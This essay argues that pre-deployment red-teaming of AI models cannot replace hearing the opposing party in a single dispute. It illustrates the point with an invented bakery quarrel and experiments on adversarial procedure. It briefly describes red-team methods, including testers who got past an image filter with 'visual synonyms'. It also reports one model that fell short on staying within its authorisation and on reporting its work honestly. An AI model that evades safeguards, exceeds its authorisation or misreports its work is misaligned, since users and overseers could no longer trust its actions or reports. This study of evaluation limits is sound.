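# Why pre-deployment red-teaming cannot represent the opposing party in individual cases

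## What does a red team test, and what does an opposing party do?

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or probing an AI system to find harmful or unwanted behaviour. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, do much of this work before they release a model. They use what they find to repair the model and to decide whether to release it. People bring these assistants their disputes with landlords, employers and business partners. The assistant then has only a one-sided account, a description of the dispute by one party with no reply from the other. Courts and arbitrators have long dealt with this problem by hearing the opposing party, the person whose interests conflict with the first speaker's and who could answer the story. A red team is also a kind of adversary, but whether red-teaming can take the place of hearing the opposing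 party depends on what each of them does.

An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023, and his successor revoked, gave a much-quoted definition of red-teaming: "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". This definition leaves a lot open. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) compared six exercises, most of them run by companies, and found that they differed in purpose, in who did the testing and in what happened to the results. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* that some testers use "adversarial" to mean imitating a malicious user, while others use it for any test under extreme or unexpected conditions.

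In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) want "red teaming" to cover more than testing, including the question of whether a problem needs AI at all. They trace the name to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. Cold War simulations at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, used red for the Soviet Union, and the US National Security Agency brought the idea into computer security in the 1980s. In the war games, someone on the home side played the enemy, who took no part.

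### One exercise from start to finish

Before a red team attacks a model, someone has to choose which harms to look for. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI does this. Internal teams generally make the first selection because they have seen the early test results. Ideally, they attach a question to each area, in the form "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" The priorities included the natural sciences, cybersecurity and power-seeking behaviour for the language model GPT-4, and misinformation and bias for the image generator DALL-E 3. The paper's illustrative list of areas includes law, with questions about the model's abilities and limits in legal work, its overconfidence, and its tendency to invent citations. None of these questions mentions the person on the other side of the legal matter,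 although "to whom" could include that person.

Human testers write some of the attacks, and programs generate the rest. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, of which 190 were automated. In a typical automated method, an attacking model drafts a prompt, receives the target's response, and revises the prompt. What the attackers look for depends heavily on their instructions. Feffer and colleagues tested this by running 22,500 attacks on five target models with 45 versions of the instructions, keeping the attacking model and its method the same. Very broad instructions (find "physical harm") and very specific ones (get directions for making ricin) both led to more successful attacks than instructions in between. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included worked examples and less often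 when they included explicit definitions of harm. Feffer and colleagues conclude that the instructions limit which harms an exercise can reveal.

Most attacks are also short. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or reuse red-teaming datasets. Twenty saw the work as searching the enormous space of possible prompts, and 19 concentrated on single-turn prompts, which involve one message and one answer. Fifteen of the 22 were doctoral students and only three came from industry, so little may be learned from these interviews about the large laboratories, some of which routinely test longer conversations.

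Somebody then grades the answers. At OpenAI, testers record each prompt with the model's response, a category, a risk rating (such as low, medium or high) and notes on how they arrived at the rating. Staff compare these records with the company's policies on what its models may do. If no policy covers an example, they decide whether to write one or to change the behaviour they want. In automated exercises, a classifier or a second model can do the grading, and the results are often reported as an attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that produced the unwanted behaviour. Outside testers and the company may disagree about what is acceptable, as Ahmad and colleagues admit, but the company decides what the model should do.

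Developers then patch the problems that red teamers find. Red teamers working on the DALL-E systems got past the block on sexually explicit pictures with "visual synonyms", requests for something that merely looks like the forbidden content, and OpenAI strengthened the block before release. With DALL-E 3, the company also turned testers' prompts into a repeatable test. It used GPT-4 to generate more prompts from the originals, then used a GPT-4 classifier to check that the system either refused each offending request or rewrote it before making any image. Majumdar and colleagues add a step that is easy to skip, checking that the fix has not caused a new problem.

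The developer then decides whether to release the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, is a recent example of the evidence behind such a decision. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to harmful single-message requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, and did about as well as its predecessor over longer conversations. It improved on both when testers added the safety instructions that Anthropic uses on its own website. Anthropic released the model, with extra safeguards on the version open to the public. Later that month, OpenAI halted the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws*, the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short in internal tests on staying within its authorisation and on how it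 reported its work to users.

Both decisions concerned a whole model. A red team may try thousands of prompts, and it uses the results to judge the model's policy, meaning the general pattern by which the model turns any input into a response, rather than its response to one person. Judging the policy makes sense when the decision is whether millions of people should have access, but the judgement has well-known limits. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes red-teaming results as a snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions.

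### How the other side gets a hearing

An opposing party takes part in a single case, an actual dispute between identifiable people with its own facts. Adversarial procedure is the set of rules that lets both sides take part in deciding it. The person facing the claim first gets notice, meaning they learn of the claim and have time to prepare an answer. Each side then presents evidence and argument and may reply to the other's. The chance to reply matters because people often cannot tell which of their own facts are important until they have heard the other side's story. Finally, someone who belongs to neither side makes a decision that binds those parties in that dispute. Solum's *Procedural Justice* (2004) calls notice and an opportunity to be heard the most basic procedural rights, but observes that the US Supreme Court seems willing to let them give way when the balance of interests goes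 against them.

Fuller (1978), in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, argued that adjudication takes more than a fair-minded judge. For him, its distinguishing feature is that the affected person takes part through an assured opportunity to present proofs and reasoned arguments. A livestock judge at an agricultural fair is supposed to be impartial and may know a great deal about cattle, but nothing in the office guarantees the owner of the losing cow a hearing. An assistant could likewise take great care to be fair to absent people without guaranteeing them a hearing.

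Fuller also borrowed an analysis of the verb "to accuse" from the logician Gottlob Frege. An accusation presupposes an accuser, an accused, someone to hear the charge, an act, and a principle under which the act is wrong. One person can supply all of these without the accused speaking.

### Dana, Lee and the $12,000

In an invented example, Dana and Lee own a bakery together. Dana tells an AI assistant that Lee took $12,000 from the business account without asking. She wants a demand letter and wants to cut off his access to the account today. Every item on Frege's list is present. Dana accuses Lee before the assistant, the act is the withdrawal, and the principle is that one owner does not take the firm's money without the other's consent. Lee is named in the conversation but has not given his side.

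Dana has not told the assistant that in March she agreed by email to repay, in instalments, a loan that Lee had made to the business. She may have forgotten the email, thought it irrelevant, or preferred not to mention it, but the assistant's position is the same in each case. Her agreement is an omitted fact, a relevant fact that the user knows but has not told the system. Unknown to Dana, the bookkeeper told Lee that Dana had approved this payment. That is a private fact, a relevant fact that the opposing party knows and the user does not. Lee also needs the account to pay the staff on Friday.

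Questioning the user can bring out omitted facts but not private ones. If the assistant asked Dana whether the business owed Lee any money, she might well mention the March email. No question could get her to reveal the bookkeeper's remark, because she doesn't know about it. She would have to ask somebody else, and at the moment she has no reason to think there is anything to ask about.

Suppose Lee joins the conversation. He can add new facts, deny facts already stated, frame the matter differently, propose a competing standard, point out consequences that Dana did not see, and use his authority to concede or settle. These six contributions are distinct and come from different sources, though they are easy to lump together as "his side of the story".

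The new facts are the email and the bookkeeper's remark. A denial is different because it may add no information about the bakery. If Lee had no email or bookkeeper to cite and simply said Dana's account was untrue, the assistant would have no more evidence than before, but a claim it had treated as background would now be in dispute, and Dana would have to support it. Here the denial is more awkward, because "without asking" may be literally accurate. Lee may never have asked Dana herself and thought he had her approval through the bookkeeper. The bookkeeper may have been mistaken, or may have read the March agreement as approval for every payment under it. We can't tell from either owner's account alone.

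Lee would also frame the event differently. Framing is the choice of what a dispute is about, which words describe it and which standard applies. Much of Dana's framing comes from the word "took". Lee would call the $12,000 a repayment, and the questions would then be how much the business still owed him and whether he drew more than the agreed instalment. They would still have a dispute, but a demand letter about it would read quite differently.

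A framing usually implies a standard, so these two contributions are hard to separate. The difference is clear when the parties agree on what happened and what to call it but still disagree about the rule. Dana and Lee might both come to call the payment an early instalment, yet differ over whether paying early needs both owners' consent. Fuller noticed that a person who claims something as a right, unlike a beggar or a robber, necessarily asserts some principle by which others can test the claim. Dana's principle is consent before each withdrawal. Lee might answer that the March agreement was the consent, or that an owner may rely on what the firm's own bookkeeper tells him. Which principle is better depends on the law where they live and on what they have agreed. An assistant might know the law perfectly well, but nobody in the conversation has a reason to argue for Lee's principle against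 Dana's.

If Dana cuts off Lee's access today, the staff may not get their wages on Friday. She may know when payday is but not have made the connection, and an assistant might help her make it by asking who runs the payroll. Lee makes it at once because he would have to deal with the problem. But an opponent will not necessarily bring out every consequence. Fuller imagined a lawsuit in which a court finds a railway negligent for not building an underpass at one crossing. If the same reasoning applies all along the line, construction accidents might kill more people than the underpasses would save, and a suit between one injured person and the railway is poorly suited to revealing that. Similarly, the bakery's staff are not parties to the quarrel, and their wages come up only because Lee happens to share the problem.

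Unlike the rest, the authority to concede or settle cannot be replaced by any amount of information. Lee can admit that he should have called Dana first. He can offer to put back $4,000 until the next instalment is due, or agree that both owners must sign for large withdrawals. An assistant could draft the same offer word for word, and even predict correctly that Lee would accept it, but Dana would still not have an agreement. A story Fuller told for another purpose illustrates this. A collector named Timken left her paintings to two museums "in equal shares" without saying which museum should get which paintings. The right place for each painting depended on where all the others went, so the two sides had no clear issue to argue before a judge. One museum's attorney said that they were good friends and would work it out somehow, which he could say because he spoke for that museum.

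Dana's two requests affect Lee differently. A demand letter tells him what she claims and lets him answer before anything further happens. If she cuts off his access, he can answer only after it has taken effect.

Pre-deployment red-teaming evaluates a model's policy on scenarios that somebody chose before release. This report examines the claim that no result of such testing, however good, can replace an opposing party who contests the facts and framing of one live case and can bind himself to its outcome. A red team could include a quarrel between two bakers in its tests, and a developer could train a model to ask about earlier agreements before it drafts anything. Dana and Lee would probably both be better off with that model, but if the claim is right, the model would still not represent Lee.

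## Does hearing the other side lead to better decisions?

If the assistant helped Dana without hearing from Lee, Lee could complain that it got the story wrong. He had a copy of the March email and knew what the bookkeeper had told him, but the assistant had neither piece of information. He could also complain that he was entitled to take part in a decision that affects him. That complaint is about standing rather than accuracy, so it would hold even if Dana's accusation were true.

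Fuller's view that adjudication rests on an assured chance to present proofs and reasoned arguments supports the complaints about both standing and accuracy. On standing, he compared judges with voters. People don't condemn a voter who falls asleep during a candidate's broadcast as they would a judge who sleeps through a lawyer's argument, because only the judge has a duty to listen. His point about accuracy is less direct. Parties to a lawsuit can influence the result only through proofs and arguments, so the proceeding would be a farce if the judge didn't try to decide rationally. A judge also has to defend a decision on general grounds, unlike two farmers who trade potatoes for onions, who only need the trade to suit them both.

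This explains what a hearing is for, but doesn't show whether judges who hear both sides make fewer mistakes. In a separate essay on the adversary system, Fuller made a claim that psychologists could test. He thought people tend to "judge too swiftly in terms of the familiar", before they know a case fully, and that hearing two opposed advocates curbs this tendency.

### One voice or two

The psychologist John Thibaut, the law professor Laurens Walker and the graduate student Allan Lind tested Fuller's claim in 1972. Damaska, in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*, describes their experiment in detail and then criticizes it. College students acted as judges and decided whether a man who had reacted violently to an assault in a tavern brawl had acted in lawful self-defence. The researchers wrote 50 short statements of fact, half suggesting that his reaction was justified and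 half that it was not. They led half of the students to expect that the defendant was guilty.

In the adversary version, one student sat at a table marked "prosecution" and announced the 25 damaging statements, and another sat at a "defense" table and announced the 25 helpful ones. In the other version, one person announced all 50, in the same two groups. Among students with no prior expectation, the format made no statistically significant difference to the verdicts. Among those who expected guilt, significantly more decided against the defendant when one person had announced all the statements. The difference was largest partway through, when the students had heard only the damaging statements.

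Both groups received the same 50 facts, so the second speaker's effect did not come from extra information. Perhaps seeing a second person waiting to speak reminded the students that there was more to come. The result gives Fuller some support, but only for people who had already partly made up their minds.

Damaska accepted the result but doubted that it had much to do with finding the truth. The students took every statement as true and had no evidence to assess, which made their task more like listening to closing speeches than conducting a trial. The researchers also had no correct verdict to compare the students' decisions with, so the students who followed their bias may have been right. A procedure that makes people slower to convict will reduce wrongful convictions but may also increase wrongful acquittals, so the total number of mistakes could rise or fall. Damaska compared the case,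 which had 25 facts on each side, to the fable of the donkey standing between two equal haystacks, because it was so evenly balanced that a small influence could decide it.

He also thought the experiment's version of inquisitorial procedure left out its main feature. In much of continental Europe, where courts use this procedure, the judge reads a file on the case beforehand and questions the witnesses personally. The students in the experiment only listened, as they did in the adversary version. Damaska suggested a better test. Researchers would film a staged crime, list every fact that a viewer could observe, and show the film to people who would then testify as witnesses. The researchers could also plant a false witness. Judges would either question the witnesses themselves or listen while two lawyers did so, and the researchers would check the judges' findings against the list.

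Damaska did not expect either system to be clearly better. A judge who has read the file forms a theory early and tends to be more receptive to evidence that fits it. Lawyers prepare their witnesses, who may then fill gaps in their memories with details that suit the lawyer's case, and a skilled cross-examiner can make an honest witness look unreliable. Both parties may also want to keep the same fact from the judge. If Dana and Lee had both been paying staff in cash to avoid tax, it would probably never come up at a hearing, even with both of them present.

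### Who looks for the evidence?

Defenders of adversary procedure had long claimed that partisan lawyers find more facts than neutral investigators. Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, tested this with 104 first-year law students, who acted as lawyers in a similar brawl case. The students bought facts with points, and each new fact cost more than the last, as evidence tends to in real investigations. After five rounds of buying, they chose which facts to pass on to the judge. Half were told to serve a client and expected to earn more if the client won. The other half were told to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. The researchers also set whether 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the facts a student found favoured that student's side.

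The partisans did search harder, but only when most of the facts were against them. With 25 per cent of the facts in their favour, they bought about 26 facts on average, compared with about 20 for the neutral students. When the facts were balanced or favourable, the two groups did not differ significantly. Lind and colleagues suggest that neutral investigators stop once they feel sure of what happened, while partisans with a weak case have to keep searching until they have enough to win. Under every arrangement, between 18 and 20 different facts reached the judge.

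The mix of facts changed because the partisan lawyers passed on almost nothing that hurt their own side. The table gives the share of facts favouring one party, among those the lawyers found and among those the judge received.

| Share favouring the party, as found | Two neutral lawyers | A partisan for the party and a neutral lawyer | Two opposed partisans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | about 25% | about 33% | about 36% |
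| 50% | about 50% | 60% | about 50% |
| 75% | about 75% | 88% | about 64% |

Two opposed partisans cancelled each other out when the evidence was balanced and helped the weaker party when it was not. Lind and colleagues saw this as insurance against bad luck in the search. If the evidence is even but the first facts found happen to favour one side, the other side's extra digging helps correct the imbalance. But if one party has a weak case, the same digging makes the case look better than it is. The researchers set how much of the evidence favoured each side, so the experiment cannot show which happens more often in real disputes.

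The pairing of a partisan with a neutral lawyer is the closest match for Dana and her assistant. In these pairs, the evidence shifted by roughly ten percentage points towards the party with the partisan, even when that party already had most of the facts on its side. The neutral lawyers honestly reported what they found, but they had no reason to look for more on behalf of the party without an advocate. Dana's assistant is in a weaker position than the neutral lawyers, who could buy facts from the same pool as the partisan, because most of what it knows about the bakery comes from Dana.

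This comparison is limited because the students never answered each other's evidence, which is a large part of what an opponent does. They worked in separate cubicles, some of their supposed opponents did not exist, and the researchers matched them into pairs afterwards. Lind and colleagues also measured only what reached the judge, so we don't know whether a shift of ten points would have changed a verdict.

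### When one side is missing

In both experiments, the judge was supposed to receive facts favouring each side. In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) withheld one side's arguments from some participants, which makes their study the closest to the situation of an assistant with a single user. They gave students summaries of six legal disputes and asked them to predict how many of 20 jurors, who had read the arguments for both sides, would vote for the plaintiff. Some students read only a paragraph of background, some also read one side's arguments, and some read everything.

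The students who read one side knew they were missing the other, because they were told repeatedly that the jurors had seen more. The students also knew that their side had been assigned at random, so they had no reason to think it was the better one.

One of the disputes involved David Thornton, a union representative on a routine visit to a drugstore. The manager told him he could no longer talk to employees on the shop floor, and Thornton replied that he would rather be arrested than change his routine. The manager had him arrested for trespassing, and he sued for false arrest. The background paragraph mentioned that the union contract allowed the manager's demand and that the store had never enforced this rule before. Thornton's side argued that the store had used the arrest to intimidate him, and the store's side argued that it had merely exercised its contract rights. A reader could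 have guessed most of either argument from the background.

The students still leaned towards the side they had read. In the first experiment, which had 137 students, those who read only the plaintiff's arguments predicted an average of 12.3 votes for the plaintiff, while those who read only the defendant's predicted 9.5. Students who read both predicted 11.3. The gap was widest in close cases with persuasive arguments on both sides, which are presumably the cases where people most want advice.

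The students also gave a range of votes that they were 90 per cent sure contained the right answer. The ranges were slightly narrower among students who had read one side, averaging 10.4 votes against 11.1 for those who had read both. Students who had read one side should have been less sure, because they had to guess both what the jurors would think and what the other side would argue. Brenner and colleagues suggest that people take the coherence of a single argument as a sign that they understand the case, while two conflicting arguments make them hesitate.

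The effect on accuracy was less consistent. Students who read only the plaintiff's side missed the real vote by 22 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for those who read both sides and 18 for those who read only the defendant's. The researchers then ran a version with 203 students and videotaped actors, who argued each side for nearly four minutes in the style of a closing speech. The gap between the two sides' audiences grew to almost five votes, and students who heard only one side were again more confident. They were also slightly less accurate, but this difference was not statistically significant. The study therefore gives strong evidence that people lean towards the side they have heard, but weaker evidence that this makes them less accurate. It also measured accuracy by how well students predicted other students' votes, and those other students could have been wrong about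 the law.

In the last experiment, 149 Stanford students each read one side of two civil cases. Half made their predictions as before. The other half were first asked whether they expected the unseen arguments to be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. The gap between readers of the two sides was 7.1 votes out of 20 without the question and 2.7 with it.

The answers to the extra question suggest why it worked. On a five-point scale where 3 meant equally strong, the students rated the unseen side at 2.8, only slightly weaker. They apparently had a reasonable opinion of the other side but had not considered it until somebody asked. Most also knew that seeing both sides should make them more confident. Sixty per cent said it would, although the earlier groups had behaved in the opposite way.

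Brenner and colleagues wrote the arguments so that neither side had any facts beyond the shared background. (The Thornton example is a slight exception, since the store's argument gives a reason for enforcing the rule that is not in the background.) The students who imagined the other side therefore only had to imagine a different reading of facts they already had, and the study shows that a one-line question gets people to do that much better. Because the other side had practically no facts of its own, the study does not show that imagining that side can replace such facts, or that an assistant needs only to ask itself how strong Lee's case might be.

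In the bakery case, the same question might well lead the assistant to suspect that Lee would call the $12,000 a repayment or claim some kind of permission. That would help the assistant frame the dispute and choose the standard to apply. But it could not learn what the bookkeeper had said to Lee by estimating how strong Lee's case is. At best, the assistant would become suitably unsure whether Lee had permission, and somebody would still have to ask him.

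### What silence can prove

Economists have asked what a decision maker can learn from people who want to win. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compared an arbitrator who investigates alone with one who hears both parties argue their cases. Shin assumed that the arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as the parties, so that any benefit of hearing them could not come from their knowing more. He showed that hearing them still leads to strictly better decisions, because the arbitrator can allocate the burden of proof, which determines who loses if nobody proves anything.

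A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can work. Suppose Dana and Lee disagree about whether Dana approved the payment, and an arbitrator thinks each is equally likely to be right. Both can hide evidence but not forge it. Lee keeps good records, so if he is right, he has an 80 per cent chance of being able to prove it. If Dana is right, she has a 40 per cent chance of being able to prove it.

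The arbitrator announces that Lee will lose if nobody proves anything. If Dana is right, she wins with or without proof. If Lee is right, he loses only in the 20 per cent of cases where he has no proof. Since each of them is right half the time, the arbitrator is wrong in 10 per cent of cases. Now suppose the arbitrator investigates alone and finds the truth 60 per cent of the time, the average of the parties' 80 and 40 per cent chances of having proof. In the other 40 per cent of cases, the arbitrator guesses and is wrong half the time, so the error rate is 20 per cent. In general, if the parties' chances of having proof are *a* and *b*, the error rate is (1 − max(*a*, *b*))/2 with a hearing and (1 − (*a* + *b*)/2)/2 without one.

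The hearing works better because the arbitrator can treat silence as evidence. If someone with good records produces no proof, he is probably in the wrong, and the better his records, the stronger that inference. In an earlier version of the paper, Shin (1996) attributed the whole advantage to increasing returns of this kind. In the example, suppose Dana's chance of having proof is 60 per cent. Raising Lee's chance from 40 to 60 per cent then does not change the error rate, but raising it from 60 to 80 per cent halves the error rate. An arbitrator who works alone gains the same amount from each improvement.

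None of this helps if Lee doesn't know that there is a dispute. His silence in Dana's conversation with the assistant isn't evidence against him, because he had no notice and no chance to answer. The assistant could still place the burden of proof on Dana by asking her for the bank statement and any agreements between the owners about money, and treating "without asking" as unproven until she produced them. In the example, this would work as well as hearing both parties, provided that Dana had the better records. But the example assumes that proof settles the matter, and even Dana's complete records would not include the bookkeeper's remark.

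Shin's arbitrator also draws all the right conclusions from silence, but real people may not. Block, Parker, Dusek and Vyborna tested adversarial and inquisitorial procedures on people in 2000. *Deterrence, settlement, and litigation under adversarial versus inquisitorial systems* (Guerra, Maraki and colleagues, 2022) summarises the design. A referee had to decide between "Mr. Right", who deserved to win, and "Mr. Wrong", who had information that would discredit his own case. Under adversarial rules, the two parties controlled the evidence and the referee stayed passive until the decision. Under inquisitorial rules, the referee controlled the inquiry and the parties were only witnesses.

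When only Mr. Wrong knew the discrediting information, the inquisitorial referee was more likely to uncover it and decided more accurately. When Mr. Right had a clue about it, both results reversed. This is probably because a party without a clue about what to ask has no better idea than the referee and less power to find out.

Lee may have such a clue. If Dana approved the payment and is now hiding it, Lee knows from the bookkeeper's remark what to ask her about. If she approved it in a note that nobody else saw, he wouldn't know to ask for the note, and a persistent questioner in charge of the inquiry might find out more than he could. An opposing party is therefore most useful when he knows something about what the other side is holding back. Long-time business partners are more likely to know this than strangers in a traffic accident.

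The study supports judge-led questioning, but this finding applies less to an assistant than it seems to. The inquisitorial referee could question both Mr. Right and Mr. Wrong, while Dana's assistant can question only Dana and doesn't know which of the two she is. Real inquisitorial courts also hear both parties. In the continental procedure that Damaska describes, the parties can add questions after the judge has finished with a witness, both sides then argue about the evidence, and the defence has the last word. Researchers who compare inquisitorial and adversarial systems disagree about who should ask the questions, but they all assume that both parties are present.

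In *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, Block and Parker (2000) used the same experiments to examine cases where the decisive fact never came out. These cases matter for Shin's argument because the referee has to draw a conclusion from what nobody said. The referees did not reason as Shin's model requires, and Guerra and colleagues report that inquisitorial decisions were more accurate in these cases, contrary to Shin's prediction. Adversarial referees were more inclined to divide the money equally. An equal split can be sensible when a claim is partly right, but if Lee was entitled to either all of the $12,000 or none of it, giving him $6,000 is wrong either way.

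The laboratory evidence is mixed. Guerra and colleagues also mention a 2008 experiment by Boudreau and McCubbins, in which competition between two expert witnesses led both to tell the truth and improved the jurors' decisions. Still, Shin's result is best taken as what a hearing could achieve with a decision maker who reasons flawlessly about silence, rather than as a prediction of what people do.

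### Unequal opponents

The outcome of an adversarial procedure also depends on the parties. In *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, Kobayashi and Froeb (2000) treated the two procedures as different ways of estimating a quantity. Their adversarial court sees the most favourable piece of evidence from each side and uses the difference between them, while their inquisitorial court averages everything it finds. The parties have better information but the judge is neutral, and neither procedure is always better. In *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, Demougin and Deffains found that an adversarial system achieves any given level of justice at a lower social cost. They still thought an inquisitorial system might be preferable, because adversarial parties can investigate only as much as they can afford, which can lead to large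 inequalities.

Guerra and colleagues studied litigation spending in an experiment where the party who spends more on a lawsuit wins. They represented a more inquisitorial court by giving the party in the right a head start. If the damages at stake are δ and the head start is θ, the two sides should together spend δ − θ on average, so a larger head start means less spending. Participants did spend less under the more inquisitorial rules. They also settled fewer cases and tended to take more care to avoid causing harm, although the effect on care was not always statistically significant. This is useful evidence about costs, but it can't show that inquisitorial judges find the truth more often, because the head start already assumes that their inquiries favour whoever is right.

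Hearing Lee would therefore not guarantee a good decision. He might argue badly, or have less time and money than Dana. If he argued much better than she did, the assistant could end up too sympathetic to him instead.

### Being heard

Lee's complaint about standing does not depend on any of these results. Thibaut and Walker's later theory, which *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure* summarises, separates such complaints from accuracy by distinguishing disputes about what is true from disputes about how to divide something both sides want. They thought inquisitorial procedure puts truth first and adversarial procedure puts justice between the parties first. Most quarrels involve both kinds of dispute. Whether Dana approved the payment is a matter of fact, but how quickly a struggling bakery should repay one of its owners is mostly a conflict of interest, and no investigator could find the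 answer in the accounts.

Crombag (2003) notes in *Adversarial or Inquisitorial* that people given a choice in experiments invariably preferred adversarial procedure for themselves, whichever system their own country used. But Sevier (2014) found in *The Truth-Justice Tradeoff* that people's views of the truth and justice adversarial procedure provides depended heavily on the outcome of the dispute, while their views of inquisitorial procedure did not change with the outcome.

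On Fuller's account, this is not a serious problem for adversarial procedure, because a hearing guarantees the parties' participation rather than their satisfaction. A litigant who loses and goes home furious has still taken part. But he thought that hearings were badly suited to problems in which every part of the answer depends on all the others. Within that limit, the guarantee gives Lee something that no improvement in the assistant's guesses would provide. He can object if a judge sleeps through his argument, because the judge owed him attention. But if the assistant thinks of his best argument and leaves it out of Dana's letter, Lee has no hearing to complain about and will probably never know about the omission.

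## Why can a passed red-team test not settle a particular dispute?

Suppose the developer of Dana's assistant had tested it before release on 3,000 invented quarrels between business partners, and the graders had found nothing wrong with any of its replies. That record would be good evidence about the model's policy, so Dana could reasonably say that Lee has little to fear from the assistant, even if nobody asks him anything. But Lee's complaint is about one particular bakery, which the graders had never heard of.

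### What 3,000 clean results show

Testers who see no failures can still calculate how common failures might be. If a model fails in a fraction *p* of conversations and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean results in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a failure rate of 0.1 per cent and 3,000 trials, this comes to just under 5 per cent. If the true rate were any higher, the testers would have had a better than 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. They can therefore put an upper bound of about 0.1 per cent on the rate, with 95 per cent confidence. (A handy shortcut is to divide three by the number of trials.)

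That bound still allows 1,000 failures in a million conversations, and nobody can tell from it which conversations those would be. The failures might be scattered at random, or nearly all of them might occur when the user leaves out an earlier agreement between the partners. If one conversation in a hundred is of that kind, the model could fail in 10 per cent of them and still meet the bound.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the number of incidents after release the same way, by multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries. The estimate depends on which of its three definitions of failure is used. The narrowest covers only harmful answers, the next adds failures to refuse, and the widest also includes gibberish. A polite letter that accuses the wrong partner is harmful, but a grader who has read only Dana's message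 can't tell it from one that accuses the right partner.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) defends clean results against critics who think they are nearly worthless. A model that causes harm in 1 per cent of trials has less than a 5 per cent chance of passing 299 trials without causing any, and many public test sets are larger than that. Rare harms are much harder to assess. Kaur shows that if a harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean trials can't shift the odds between that rate and one half as high by a factor of two. Generalising from any of these results also requires that the test prompts resemble what users will send, and that the model has learned more than how to pass those prompts.

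The rate argument is fairly weak on its own. One failure in a thousand would be an excellent record for a human adviser, and Dana could reasonably prefer a lawyer with that record. But Lee would still get to reply to the lawyer's letter, however good the record was.

By Kaur's measure, a result is evidence for one hypothesis over another to the extent that it is more likely under the first than the second. Suppose a skilled attack breaks 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of safe ones. One failed attempt is then as informative as about 4,400 clean results from ordinary prompts when the harm rate in question is 0.1 per cent. If the attack breaks 90 per cent of both, its failure is no evidence about whether the model is safe.

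Kaur applies this to hypotheses about models, but it also applies to the bakery. The assistant was equally likely to pass its 3,000 tests whether or not the bookkeeper told Lee that Dana had approved the payment, so the pass is no evidence about what the bookkeeper said. Another million tests would not change this. The tests can help Lee only by showing that the model handles messages like Dana's well.

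### The same message from different bakeries

Suppose 1,000 users send Dana's message word for word, and 300 of their partners have an answer that would show the accusation to be wrong. The assistant sees the same text every time. If it always sides with the user, it is wrong 300 times. If it always sides with the absent partner, it is wrong 700 times. If it tries to be fair by siding with the user at random 70 per cent of the time, to match the true proportion, it is wrong about 420 times.

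Let *p* be the share of these cases in which the partner has a good answer, and let *s* be the probability that the assistant sides with the user. The assistant's expected error rate is *sp* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *p*). This is a weighted average of *p* and 1 − *p*, so it cannot fall below the smaller of the two. The same limit applies to a wise and impartial human who has only Dana's message.

Real messages differ in informative ways. A capable model might become more suspicious because Dana wrote "without asking" rather than "without permission". Each kind of message then has its own *p*, and a better model can come closer to the minimum for each. The figure of 300 is also invented. If partners in Lee's position hardly ever have a good answer, the minimum is close to zero and the argument matters little in practice. It matters most when *p* is near a half.

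A tester can avoid the problem by inventing the facts as well as the message. The tester then knows whether the imaginary partner had permission and can mark the reply accordingly. Tests that pair accounts from both sides can even reveal that a model favours whoever is speaking. But when Dana writes in, nobody has an established set of facts against which to mark the reply.

The assistant can lower the minimum number of errors by asking questions. Suppose it asks all 1,000 users whether the business owed their partner money, and 200 say that it did. The partner has a good answer in 180 of those cases and in 120 of the other 800. If the assistant sides with the partner when the user reports a debt and with the user otherwise, it is wrong in 20 + 120 = 140 cases instead of 300. Further questions could lower the number again, but not to zero, because some users will lie and others, like Dana,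 don't know the decisive fact.

The assistant can also decline to pick a side. It could tell Dana that she can demand the money back if Lee had no permission, but if he was collecting a debt, they need to work out how much the business owed him. This answer could be correct for all 1,000 users, because the bound applies only to replies that commit to one side. But the 700 users with a sound complaint would get less help than they wanted, and Dana would still have to find out which condition holds.

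A demand letter can be conditional too, asking Lee to explain the withdrawal by Thursday and saying what Dana will do if he has no explanation. Her other request, to lock Lee out of the account, is harder to soften, since by this evening he will either have access or not. The assistant should consider how bad each mistake would be as well as how likely it is. Suppose that wrongly locking Lee out does five times as much damage as wrongly leaving him with access. With *p* at 0.3, the expected damage is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 from locking him out and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 from waiting, so the assistant should advise Dana to wait, even though she is probably right.

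### Which cases are alike?

Dana could answer that a well-tested model must have learned what usually lies behind a message like hers. But before a verdict from the tests can apply to her quarrel, somebody has to decide that the tested quarrels resemble it in the ways that matter. In *Analogical Reasoning*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2021) breaks this kind of inference into five steps. An earlier case has certain features, a new case shares some of them, and the law treated the earlier case in a certain way. The fourth step, and the hardest, is finding a principle that explains that treatment. Because the principle also covers the new case, that case should come out the same way.

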